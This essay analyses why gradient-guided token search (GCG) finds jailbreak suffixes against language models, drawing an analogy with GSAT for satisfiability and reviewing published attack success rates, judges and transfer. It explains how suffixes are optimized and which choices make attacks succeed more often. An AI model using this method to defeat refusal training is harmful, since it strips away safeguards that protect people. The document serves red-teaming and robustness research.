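# Why discrete search over tokens finds adversarial suffixes so reliably

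## Token search, satisfiability and search landscapes

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that makes a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Tokens are the units of text, often words or parts of words, that the model reads and writes. The attacker adds the suffix to the end of the unchanged request, and it need not make sense to a human reader. People can write such additions by hand, but *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple automatic search could produce them reliably on open models of the time. The search starts from arbitrary text, tries changing one token at a time, and moves to whichever tested change makes a compliant answer most likely. Methods that move from a candidate to a close variant like this are called local search.

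A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token suffixes (own calculation), and any run examines only a tiny fraction of them, so it is surprising that such a search works at all. Computer scientists were similarly surprised in the early 1990s, when an equally simple procedure solved logical formulas that more systematic methods had failed to solve. Both cases can be described in terms of a search landscape, an idea that *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (Verel, Collard and Clergue, 2007) traces back to Wright's work in evolutionary biology.

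### Tokens, probabilities and refusal

A model's vocabulary is fixed before training. Common words usually get their own token, and rare ones are split into several. The example vocabulary in *COMS 4705*, Columbia University's natural language processing course, has a single token for "undoubtedly" but splits the stretched-out spelling "beeaaaach" into several.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence. A suffix affects the output only by becoming part of the sequence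 on which all later probabilities depend.

Training sets these probabilities in three stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then learns from examples of instructions with good responses, and finally from pairs of replies in which people have marked one as better. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone asks how to embezzle money, and the preferred reply declines while the rejected one begins to list steps. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on example answers and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing when it should. With GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer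 gets no reward however helpful it is.

Both kinds of training adjust the probabilities of replies without forbidding any of them. The softmax, which turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so refusal training makes a compliant opening unlikely but not impossible. An attacker can therefore work on raising that opening's probability from the first step of the search.

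### The target loss

A search needs a number to lower. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the reply begins with a chosen phrase, typically one that agrees to the request and restates it. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the whole input, suffix included, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the chosen phrase. The target loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(t_{1:H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid x_{1:n}, t_{1:i-1}).$$

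Take the harmless target "Here is a limerick", and suppose it consists of four tokens to which a model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, each computed with the preceding ones in place. Their product is 0.02, and the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. If a change to the suffix doubles the probability of the first token to 0.2 and leaves the others alone, the loss falls to 3.22. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to open with those words. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

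The loss targets the opening of a reply rather than a full answer because a request usually has many acceptable answers, and a loss built on one of them would penalise the rest. Zou and colleagues also wanted a suffix that could work for many requests, and they expected a reply that began compliantly to continue that way. They argued that targeting only the first token is not enough in text, because a suffix could make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Having the target restate the request guards against this. The loss is still only a proxy for success, which researchers judge separately by checking what the model goes on to write.

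Computing the loss exactly requires the model's probabilities, and the search below also needs gradients, which measure how much the loss changes with small changes in the input. An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, can compute both.

### Search landscapes

A search landscape consists of a set of candidates, a rule that determines which candidates are neighbours, and a score for each candidate. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) gives this general definition. *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* (2026) states it for problems where lower scores are better and the candidates are strings of fixed length over a bounded set of whole numbers. That version covers both satisfiability and token search. An assignment of true or false to 100 variables is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and a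 suffix of ten tokens is a string of ten numbers, each the index of a token in the vocabulary.

The neighbourhood of a candidate is the set of candidates reachable from it by a single allowed change. The designer of the search chooses which changes to allow, and *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (2019) points out that the same problem with the same scores has a different landscape under a different neighbourhood. For a suffix, the usual change is to replace one token with another, so a suffix of length $L$ over a vocabulary of size $V$ has $L(V-1)$ neighbours among $V^L$ candidates. To get a landscape for token search, one fixes a model, a request, a target phrase and a suffix length, and takes the target loss as the height of each point.

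In this picture, a local minimum is a candidate with no better neighbour, and a plateau is a connected set of candidates with the same score. The picture can mislead about how common local minima are, because a walker on a hillside has only a few directions to try and often reaches hollows with no way down. The ten-token suffix above has about half a million neighbours, and it is a local minimum only if none of them is better.

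### Satisfiability and GSAT

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that a formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", so it is false only when all its parts are false. In 3-SAT, every clause has three parts. No known method solves all SAT problems efficiently, and a wide range of other problems can be rewritten as SAT, so researchers use it as a standard test of search methods.

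Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, introduced GSAT, a local search for SAT. GSAT starts with a random assignment and scores it by the number of satisfied clauses. It then scores every assignment that differs in one variable and flips the variable that gives the best score, breaking ties at random. It makes this flip even if the score stays the same, which is called a sideways move, or gets worse. After a set number of flips without finding a satisfying assignment, it starts again from a new random assignment.

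A formula with three variables shows all of this:

(not *a* or *b*) and (not *b* or *c*) and (not *c* or *a*) and (*a* or *b*)

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Violated clauses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | *a* or *b* | 1 |
| false | false | true | not *c* or *a*; *a* or *b* | 2 |
| false | true | false | not *b* or *c* | 1 |
| false | true | true | not *c* or *a* | 1 |
| true | false | false | not *a* or *b* | 1 |
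| true | false | true | not *a* or *b* | 1 |
| true | true | false | not *b* or *c* | 1 |
| true | true | true | none | 0 |

Suppose GSAT starts with *a* and *b* false and *c* true, which violates two clauses. Each of the three possible flips lowers the score to 1, so GSAT picks one at random. If it flips *a*, only "not *a* or *b*" remains violated, and flipping *b* solves the formula. If it flips *c*, all three variables are false and no flip lowers the score. Flipping *c* back would raise the score to 2, so GSAT moves sideways, say by making *a* true. All three neighbours of this assignment also score 1, so the score doesn't show that flipping both *b* and *c* would solve the formula. With a limit of three flips, the try may well end with all the variables false again. GSAT then draws a new starting point. If *a* is false and *b* and *c* are true there, flipping *a* gives the solution.

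Large formulas behave much like this small one. In *An Empirical Analysis of Search in GSAT*, Gent and Walsh note that a random assignment already satisfies about seven eighths of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula, and they describe a fast climb from there followed by a long search of a plateau. In *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing*, Selman and Kautz (1993) found that pure descent took up only about the first 5% of a run on a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, and the rest was mostly wandering at a constant score. Even so, GSAT with some random moves added could solve hard formulas of 1,500 variables in under an hour, at a time when the fastest backtracking programs, which explore assignments systematically, handled about 350 variables.

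### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues call their token search Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) places it among the gradient-based methods, starting with HotFlip in 2018, that treat the choice of tokens as combinatorial optimization. The same family of searches is also used for purposes other than attacks, such as auditing models and recovering the prompt behind a generated image.

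GSAT can score every neighbour, but this is impractical for a token search because scoring one suffix means running the model on it, and there may be half a million neighbours at every step. GCG instead uses a single backward pass to roughly estimate how much each neighbour would change the loss. Each token is represented in the computation as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item and is zero everywhere except for a 1 at that token's entry. The loss is a smooth function of these entries, so the backward pass gives its slope with respect to all of them. If $g_{i,v}$ is the slope for vocabulary item $v$ at position $i$, then replacing token $u$ with token $v$ at that position should change the loss by roughly $g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$.

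The gradient's prediction is rough because a gradient describes very small changes, and swapping a token is a large change. *ADAPT* (2026), which builds on GCG to find text that activates chosen features inside a model, states the assumption that the gradient must predict the effect of the actual swap. *GlitchMiner* (2024) explains the large batches of candidates that GCG tests as a way to compensate for errors in that prediction. GCG uses the gradients only to shortlist promising replacements for each position. It then randomly samples single-token swaps from the shortlists, computes the exact loss for each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. The next step starts from the new suffix.

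In the published algorithm, GCG makes the best sampled swap without checking that it beats the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. GSAT similarly makes the least harmful flip when every flip is harmful. GCG's closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in choosing one position in advance and testing replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found that this small difference had a large effect. With the same number of evaluations on the 2023 model Vicuna-7B, GCG elicited 88 of 100 exact target strings and AutoPrompt elicited 25.

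| | GSAT | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a true or false value for every variable | a suffix of fixed length |
| Neighbour | one variable flipped | one token replaced |
| Score to lower | number of violated clauses | target loss |
| Neighbours scored at each step | all | a random sample from shortlists based on gradients |
| Move | best flip, even if sideways or worse | best sampled swap, even if worse |
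| Restarts | part of the procedure | not part of the published algorithm, but easy to add |

### Where the analogy is loose

SAT scores are counts, so the formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses has at most 431 possible scores for about 10^30 assignments (own calculation). Huge numbers of assignments must therefore tie, which makes broad plateaus unsurprising. Target losses are real numbers, and two different suffixes will seldom have exactly the same loss. GCG can still slow down, however. In the runs of Zou and colleagues, the loss fell quickly at first and then improved only gradually, a curve that looks like GSAT's descent and plateau. This resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause, since a token search may slow down because few of the swaps it samples lower the loss.

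A more serious gap is that local search works on SAT for a reason that does not carry over to language models. Wallace and Aleti (2020), in *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search*, point out that in a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables, any given variable appears in only about 3% of the clauses. Flipping one variable leaves the other 97% unchanged, so neighbours are bound to have similar scores. A language model has no explicit clauses. Its target loss is also a sum, with one term for each token of the target phrase, but there are only a handful of terms and each depends on the whole suffix, so replacing one token can change them all. If neighbouring suffixes do have related losses, the reason must lie in how the model processes text, and showing this requires measurements on models.

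The two problems also differ in what counts as success. An assignment that violates even one clause is not a solution and is often useless. Selman and Kautz give the example of planning problems, where a nearly satisfying assignment can describe a plan in which blocks shift position by magic. An adversarial suffix can succeed without reaching zero loss. If the model always outputs its most probable token, the target phrase appears as soon as each of its tokens is the most probable one at its position, and the loss can still be well above zero at that point. Token search may therefore be closer to the easy early part of a GSAT run than to the long search for a way to satisfy the last few clauses. However, a low target loss is only a good sign, whereas a SAT score of zero is a solution by definition. A model may produce the chosen opening and then refuse, or it may comply in other words.

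GSAT's failure to find a solution does not prove that a formula has none. A failed token search is equally weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

### The argument in five premises

Put in these terms, the explanation for the success of token search rests on five claims about its landscape.

1. Successful suffixes are numerous.
2. Each suffix has many neighbours.
3. The scores of neighbours are related, so the loss gives the search a direction.
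4. Traps are rare, or the search can escape from them.
5. Restarts recover most of the runs that fail.

The number of successful suffixes explains little by itself. If only one in 10^20 ten-token suffixes worked, there would still be 10^27 successful ones, but random sampling would almost certainly never find one (own calculation). Random sampling depends on the solution density, the share of candidates that succeed. Local search can work at a far lower density, provided that reducing the loss leads it toward a solution.

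Some such structure has to be present, because the "no free lunch" theorems, which Wallace and Aleti take as their starting point, show that no search method beats random sampling when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates. A neighbourhood helps when good candidates tend to have good neighbours. For ordinary prompts, where people optimize whole instructions, *SAGE* (2026) reports that similar instructions tend to perform similarly, to a degree that varies with the task. This result may not carry over to suffix search, where neighbours differ by a single token.

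A large neighbourhood helps a search make progress even when it has little guidance about which swaps to try. If one swap in 10,000 lowered the loss, a suffix with half a million neighbours would still have about 50 with lower loss. A large neighbourhood also makes true local minima less likely, although a search that tests only a sample of neighbours can still stall if it misses every improvement.

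The value of restarts depends on why runs fail. If each run independently had a 50% chance of success, five runs would all fail only once in 32 times. But failures can have a common cause. On one set of graph-colouring problems, Selman and Kautz saw almost every try end with the same clauses violated, and on a typical instance 1,000 tries of basic GSAT produced no solution. More restarts would have done little, because the landscape kept leading the search to the same place. When they changed the landscape by giving more weight to clauses left violated by earlier tries, 80 tries in 1,000 succeeded.

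Safety training cannot change one of these five things, the number of neighbours, which depends only on the vocabulary and the length of the suffix. But it does change the model's weights, and therefore the score of each candidate. This could make successful suffixes rarer, disrupt the relation between neighbouring scores, or create traps that catch every run. It could also raise the loss by a similar amount everywhere, in which case the search would have further to go but could follow the same directions. If training judges the content of an answer, as in the kind Yuan and colleagues describe, a model might open with the target phrase and then give only harmless information. The landscape would then be as easy to descend as before, but its lowest points would no longer be successful suffixes.

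## How often the search succeeds

Published success rates for GCG on one model, Llama-2-7B, range from 23.7% to 88%. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists five such figures and suggests that the randomness of the search explains the spread. Most of the spread probably has other causes, because in a test with 100 requests, chance moves a rate near 50% by only about ten points either way (own calculation). One cause is that the figures measure different things: the 88% is for a single suffix that Zou and colleagues optimized over many requests at once, while the suffixes they optimized for single requests succeeded 56% of the time. Another is the software. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for standardizing such tests, describes attack and judging programs that differ in small but consequential ways and often contain bugs.

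### Four kinds of success

Researchers count four results as success: a low target loss, the exact target text, a reply that a judge accepts as compliance, and transfer to a request or model that the search did not use. A search can achieve some of these without the others. Suppose a model refuses to write limericks, and the request is for a limerick about a lighthouse. The target is "Here is a limerick about a lighthouse", and each word is one token.

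If a model always picks the most probable token, a loss below about 0.69 guarantees the exact target text, since every target token then has a probability above one half. Above that value, the loss alone does not determine whether the model produces the target. A suffix with a loss of 1.2 can still get a reply that begins "Sorry" if the model gives the first target token, "Here", a probability of 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.6, and is almost certain of each later target token once "Here" is in place. A suffix with a loss of 6.4 can get the target word for word if each of the target's seven tokens has a probability of 0.4 and no other token is more probable (own calculations).

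A model can produce the exact target phrase without writing the limerick. It could stop after the phrase, or continue with a paragraph on the history of lighthouses. It could also skip the phrase and write a good limerick, which would be full compliance at a high loss. A suffix that gets a limerick about a lighthouse may also not work for a request about a teapot, or on another model.

### The 2023 results

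Zou and colleagues tested two of these outcomes separately. They built AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, and ran GCG on the first 100 of each against two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The strings averaged 16 tokens. In the string test, the search controlled the entire prompt, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model output the exact string. In the request test, the search controlled a suffix after the request, and an attempt counted if the reply made a reasonable effort to do what the request asked.

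| | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string produced | 88% | 57% |
| Average loss on the string | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with a single request | 99% | 56% |

The search nearly always succeeded on Vicuna, but it failed on more than 40% of requests on Llama-2. Even on Vicuna, success depended on the search method, since two earlier optimizers produced none of the exact strings on either model.

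Later measurements agree with the 2023 results on Vicuna but not on Llama-2. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports GCG success rates of 78% to 83% on Vicuna and only 2% to 6% on Llama-2, using JailbreakBench, a benchmark that draws its requests from several sources. The choice of requests probably explains little of the gap with the 2023 Llama-2 results, because the rate was 6% even for requests taken from AdvBench. The judge and the details of the set-up are likelier causes.

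### Compliant openings and useful answers

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) read 800 replies that GCG had drawn from Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 to check whether a compliant opening leads to a compliant answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. By this strict standard, about 90% of the attacks failed on each model.

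The models failed to comply in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but tended to begin with the target phrase and then give an incomplete or useless answer. In one reply, a model treated a question about planting a bomb as a question about gardening. Suffixes with a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete or useless answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%.

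Zhu and colleagues also tried writing the target phrase into the model's reply and letting the model continue, which gives the same result as a perfect search. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than before. A better search would therefore have helped little for these models and this target. The remaining failures came after the target phrase, in the part of the reply that the target loss does not measure.

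Automatic judges can overstate how often the search succeeds. On Gemma-2, the success rate was about 10% when labelled by hand, but as high as nearly 40% when scored by existing judges. The false positives were all replies that looked compliant but were not, never direct refusals.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared two ways of judging whether attacks on more recent models succeeded. The first, a common shortcut, counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". They call this a prefix-based check, but it does not look for the target opening. The second uses another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the reply is harmful. They ran each attack ten times, on AdvBench and on a set of requests for harmful computer code.

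| | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Code, no refusal phrase | Code, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not used | 4.0% | not used | 12.3% |

On AdvBench, checking replies for stock refusal phrases overstated success by about 30 percentage points for both smaller models. This check did not work at all for GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before answering and seldom uses those phrases in that reasoning. Phrase matching can also make comparisons between search methods misleading. When Tan and colleagues added randomness to GCG's choices, the success rate on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 68.7% to 73.6% as measured by phrase matching, but fell from 39.9% to 37.8% as judged by GPT-4o. Both changes were within the variation between runs.

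### Does success fall with model size?

In the table above, success falls steeply as the models get larger. Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models likely have more complex and less convex loss landscapes, in which good minima are harder to find. The study reports only success rates, so it does not test this explanation. A test would have to measure a property of the landscape itself, such as how often a suffix has no better neighbour or how quickly the loss changes as tokens are replaced. Convexity is also a property of functions on continuous spaces, so the claim would need restating before anyone could test it on strings of tokens.

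The comparison also has simpler problems. The three models come from three developers and differ in their refusal training, and only the largest is a reasoning model. The runs were also short, each testing about 8% as many swaps as a run by Zou and colleagues (own calculation). This could lower the success rate most for the models that need the longest search.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, isolated the effect of model size better by comparing models within a family. They trained Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters to classify text, then used GCG to find suffixes that flipped a correct answer. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model but succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with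 124 million, and on a task about word lengths, size made no clear difference. Results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed.

Howe and colleagues found a steady decline in only one case, when they attacked the refusals of Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the only models in the comparison with safety training. They attribute the decline to that training, because in separate experiments larger models learned more robustness from the same number of adversarial examples. Flipping a label is a simpler goal than producing a phrase, so the classifier results may not carry over fully to suffixes. Still, if size alone made landscapes hard to search, the decline should have appeared more consistently.

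Success rates also vary widely among models of about the same size. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran the same search on five models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 requests from AdvBench and GPT-4 as the judge. The success rates were 11% on DeepSeek's chat model, 40% on Llama-2, 45% on Qwen2.5, 91% on Vicuna and 94% on Mistral. Something other than size must cause these differences, most likely training. None of these studies measured any property of the loss landscape, so it is unclear whether the search fails more often on some models because the loss is harder to reduce or only because it starts higher.

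### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent comparison across model generations. It tested GCG with requests from JailbreakBench and a similar collection called HarmBench. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 17% of requests for Llama-2-7B (released in 2023), 49% for Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and 5% for Qwen3-4B (2025). On JailbreakBench, the rates were 21%, 60% and 0%. The newest model was the hardest to attack, but the 2024 model was much easier than the 2023 one, so release date predicts success no better than size does.

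Ciosek and colleagues also tried random suffixes without any search, which succeeded on 8% of HarmBench requests for Llama-2 and 6% for Qwen2.5. Searching therefore raised the success rate greatly on Qwen2.5 and modestly on Llama-2. Their searches ran for only a twentieth as many steps as those of Zou and colleagues, so the low rates on Qwen3-4B do not show how often a longer search would succeed.

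The target loss is harder to use on reasoning models because it depends on everything that comes before the target text, and a reasoning model may write more than 1,000 tokens before it starts its answer. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) calls it infeasible to include all of these tokens in the optimization, and instead places the target phrase at the start of the reasoning. The model can then reconsider before it answers, which may partly explain why Tan and colleagues got so few harmful replies from GPT-OSS-20B.

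Token search can still steer such models toward other goals. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, used GCG to make two reasoning models reason longer about harmless maths questions. With ten added tokens, the average reasoning on one set of questions grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens in a Llama-based model and from 169 to 1,531 in a Qwen-based one. Ten random tokens had almost no effect. Because the search had no refusal to overcome, the result is evidence of how well it can control a reasoning model, not of how safe the model is.

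*Claudini* (2026) reports a much higher rate. In this project, AI agents designed new search algorithms and compared them with 33 published ones. One test model was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a reasoning model that reads a message and classifies it as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model classified a harmful message as safe. Across 40 messages, the best published method, a refinement of GCG, succeeded 47.5% of the time, and the best new method succeeded 80% of the time.

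In this test, unlike in that of Zhu and colleagues, a lower loss went with more success. Three published methods reached average losses of 1.23, 1.02 and 0.91, with success rates of 30%, 40% and 48%. Two new methods reached losses of 0.37 and 0.23, with success rates of 75% and 80%. This is probably because the target text included the verdict, so a model that produced the target had already done what the attacker wanted, whatever it wrote next.

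*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that prompts with a malicious suffix attached succeeded 29.9% of the time against reasoning models and 7.7% of the time against others. The low rates on some reasoning models therefore don't show that reasoning protects models in general.

### When the search is reliable

The search is most reliable when the attacker has the model's weights and plenty of computing time, and when the target output is easy for the model to produce and close to what counts as success. It becomes unreliable as any of these conditions weakens.

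Without the weights, an attacker cannot compute the gradients that GCG needs. Some other methods can search a model without gradients. One is BEAST, which Howe and colleagues tested alongside GCG, and it builds a suffix one token at a time. To use GCG, the attacker has to optimize suffixes on another model and hope they transfer, but the results are erratic. Zou and colleagues saw transfer get worse late in a run while the loss was still falling. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes optimized on DeepSeek's model worked on 11% of requests to that model and 33% of requests to Mistral, though Mistral might have answered some of those without a suffix. Transfer can also be short-lived. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that the success rate of GCG suffixes on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after JailbreakBench published them, possibly because of safety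 patches.

Howe and colleagues found that when attackers have the model's weights, success rises smoothly with the computing time spent on the attack, both for ordinary models and for models trained to resist it. A failure rate therefore means little unless the computing time is also reported.

The choice of target can matter as much as the search. Llama-3 seldom begins a reply with "Sure", the usual first word of a target. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the standard phrases with openings that suited each model and tended to lead to full answers, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%, as scored by their own stricter judge. The judge also matters, but how the model chooses its tokens seems to matter less. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports average success rates of 16.43% when the model always chose its most probable token and 14.07%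 when it sampled at random, a difference that was not significant.

On some targets, most searches fail even though a solution should exist. In a harmless test in *Claudini*, the search controlled 15 input tokens and had to make the model output a string of ten random tokens. A solution should exist because the input could include an instruction to repeat the string. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest published method still had an average loss of 4.02 when its computing budget ran out, or 2.45 after tuning, while the best agent-designed method reached 0.24.

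*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points to the same weakness with another harmless goal, making a model answer in German. When the researchers replaced the suffix tokens with vectors that could take any value, the optimization succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 28 of 30 for Qwen3-1.7B. They conclude that the discrete search had limited the token version. But such vectors need not correspond to real tokens, so their success does not show that an equally good token suffix exists.

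## How many successful suffixes exist

The first premise of the landscape account, that successful suffixes are numerous, is a claim about solution density, the share of candidates that succeed. It is easy to confuse with the claims that a solution exists and that solutions are easy to find. One working suffix proves that a solution exists, but it is little evidence of how many others there are. Even a very large number of solutions can be hard to find, because the difficulty also depends on the search method and its budget.

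### Counting suffixes

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 2^299 different suffixes of 20 tokens. If one in 2^100 of them succeeded, there would be about 2^199 successful suffixes, more than the number of atoms in the Earth, but random sampling would still need about 2^100 tries to find one. A GCG run of 500 steps with 512 evaluations each computes only about 2^18 losses, and the same number of random suffixes would have about a 2^-82 chance of including a success (own calculations).

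The figure of 2^100 is an assumption, but a simple case illustrates it. If 1,000 of the 32,000 tokens were acceptable at each of the 20 positions, whatever the other positions held, exactly one suffix in 2^100 would succeed. If a search could tell from the loss whether each position was right, it could settle the positions one by one, in about 32 tries each, or 640 in total. If the loss changed only when all 20 were right, the search would need about 2^100 tries. Real tokens do not act independently like this, but the example shows that the number of tries can depend heavily on whether partial success lowers the loss, even when the density of successful suffixes is the same.

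### The average number of solutions in 3-SAT

For random 3-SAT formulas, the average number of solutions has an exact formula. A clause with three parts is false for only one of the eight ways of setting its variables, so a given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. It satisfies $m$ independently drawn clauses with probability $(7/8)^m$. There are $2^n$ assignments of $n$ variables, and averages add up, so

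$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of solutions}] = 2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^m.$$

With 100 variables and 430 clauses, the average is about 150,000 solutions among 10^30 assignments, a density of about 10^-25 (own calculation).

This average gives a poor idea of the typical formula. At the ratio in this example, about 4.3 clauses per variable, roughly half of all formulas with 100 variables have no solution. This ratio is the satisfiability threshold, above which random formulas quickly become almost certain to have none. The average, however, falls below one solution only at about 5.2 clauses per variable. With 1,000 variables and 4,600 clauses, almost every formula has no solution, but the average is still about 2^114 (own calculations) because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

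Abbe and Montanari (2010) explain in *On the concentration of the number of solutions of random satisfiability formulas* that the typical number of solutions is hard to determine because adding a single clause can reduce the count from exponentially large to zero. They instead studied the logarithm of the count, divided by the number of variables. They proved that, for most clause ratios in a certain range, this value is nearly the same for almost all large formulas. For 3-SAT, their proven range covers formulas with fewer clauses than variables, far below the satisfiability threshold.

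*Super Strong ETH is False for Random k-SAT* (2018) shows that planted formulas, which researchers build around a known solution, tend to have more solutions than ordinary satisfiable formulas. A search that does well on planted formulas may do worse on ordinary ones.

### Density and search cost

Local search solves formulas whose solutions are far too rare to find by blind sampling. In *Search Space Structure and SLS Performance*, Hoos and Stützle plot solution density against the average number of steps taken by a GSAT variant that adds random moves, for a set of hard random 3-SAT formulas. The densities range from about 10^-20 down to 10^-32, and the averages range from about 100 to a million steps. Solutions are about a trillion times rarer in some formulas than in others, but the average number of steps varies by a factor of only about 10,000.

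Density also predicts search effort better for some formulas than for others. In *Backbone Fragility and the Local Search Cost Peak*, Singer, Gent and Smaill (2011) studied WSAT, a local search that picks a violated clause at random and flips one of its variables. For each formula, they measured the median number of flips over 1,000 runs and found the backbone, the set of variables that take the same value in every solution. When the backbone was small, formulas with more solutions reliably took fewer flips to solve. When it was large, as it is for most satisfiable formulas above the threshold, the number of solutions was a much weaker predictor of the number of flips.

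As clauses are added beyond the threshold, satisfiable formulas have fewer solutions but become easier to solve. Singer and colleagues traced the difference in difficulty to the assignments WSAT reaches early in a run, which violate only a few clauses. These assignments are farther from the nearest solution on harder formulas than on easier ones with equally large backbones. Near-solutions that are far from any solution can therefore mislead a search, regardless of how many solutions exist.

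Nobody appears to have measured the backbone of a suffix problem, meaning the set of positions where every successful suffix has the same token. Comparing successful suffixes from many independent runs on one request could at least rule out a large backbone. If two of them differed at every position, there would be no backbone.

### Solutions that the search missed

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether token searches find solutions that are known to exist. They had first tried ARCA and GBDA, two optimizers that predate GCG, on chat models. On Vicuna, the better of the two got the model to produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time, even when it could change 30 tokens. This low success rate could mean either that the model was robust or that the optimizers were weak.

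To find out, the researchers built harmless test cases for GPT-2, an older model with no refusal training. They took a piece of text such as "Barack", which GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", and put many different token sequences in front of it, sampling a million when there were too many to try them all. A few sequences change the continuation. For example, after "The first name [Barack", the model is likely to close the bracket. The researchers chose the rarest continuation they had seen, which occurred about once in a million sequences, and ran the optimizers to find any sequence that produced it. They varied the number of free tokens from 2 to 20 and also tried allowing more tokens than the known solution used.

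| Free tokens, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force succeeds on every case by design. With ten free tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000, a rate of one in a million means that about 10^41 sequences produce the target, and a million random tries would find one of them about 63% of the time (own calculations). ARCA still failed in almost nine cases out of ten. So a search guided by the model's gradients can fail even when solutions are extremely numerous and within reach of random sampling. The rate of one in a million is uncertain, because an output seen about once in a million tries could be several times rarer or more common than that.

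Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failure of these attacks was not evidence that aligned models were robust, and conjectured that a better optimizer would succeed on them. The same year, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG had a 99% success rate on Vicuna, which supports the conjecture. The two tasks differed, since Carlini and colleagues wanted particular toxic words after a harmless conversation and Zou and colleagues wanted compliance with a harmful request. But better search probably explains a large part of the improvement, because the inputs that succeed on Vicuna existed before GCG found them.

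### Estimating density by sampling

Trying random suffixes and counting the successes gives a direct estimate of solution density. Howe and colleagues did this as a baseline for their attacks on classifiers. They added ten tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and redrew all ten until the model's answer became wrong, up to 1,280 times. On some tasks their GCG runs also evaluated 1,280 candidates (own calculation), so comparing the two attacks on those tasks shows roughly how much guidance improves on random sampling.

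If the density for an input is $d$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ draws is $1-(1-d)^N$. With 1,280 draws, that chance is about 63% if the density is one in 1,280, but only about 0.1% if it is one in a million. If all 1,280 draws fail, the density is probably below about one in 430, but it could be one in 1,000 or one in 2^100 (own calculations). The baseline can identify inputs that are easy to attack, but it cannot show whether solutions for the other inputs are rare or do not exist. It also measures only how often labels flip, and flipping a label is easier than achieving a jailbreak.

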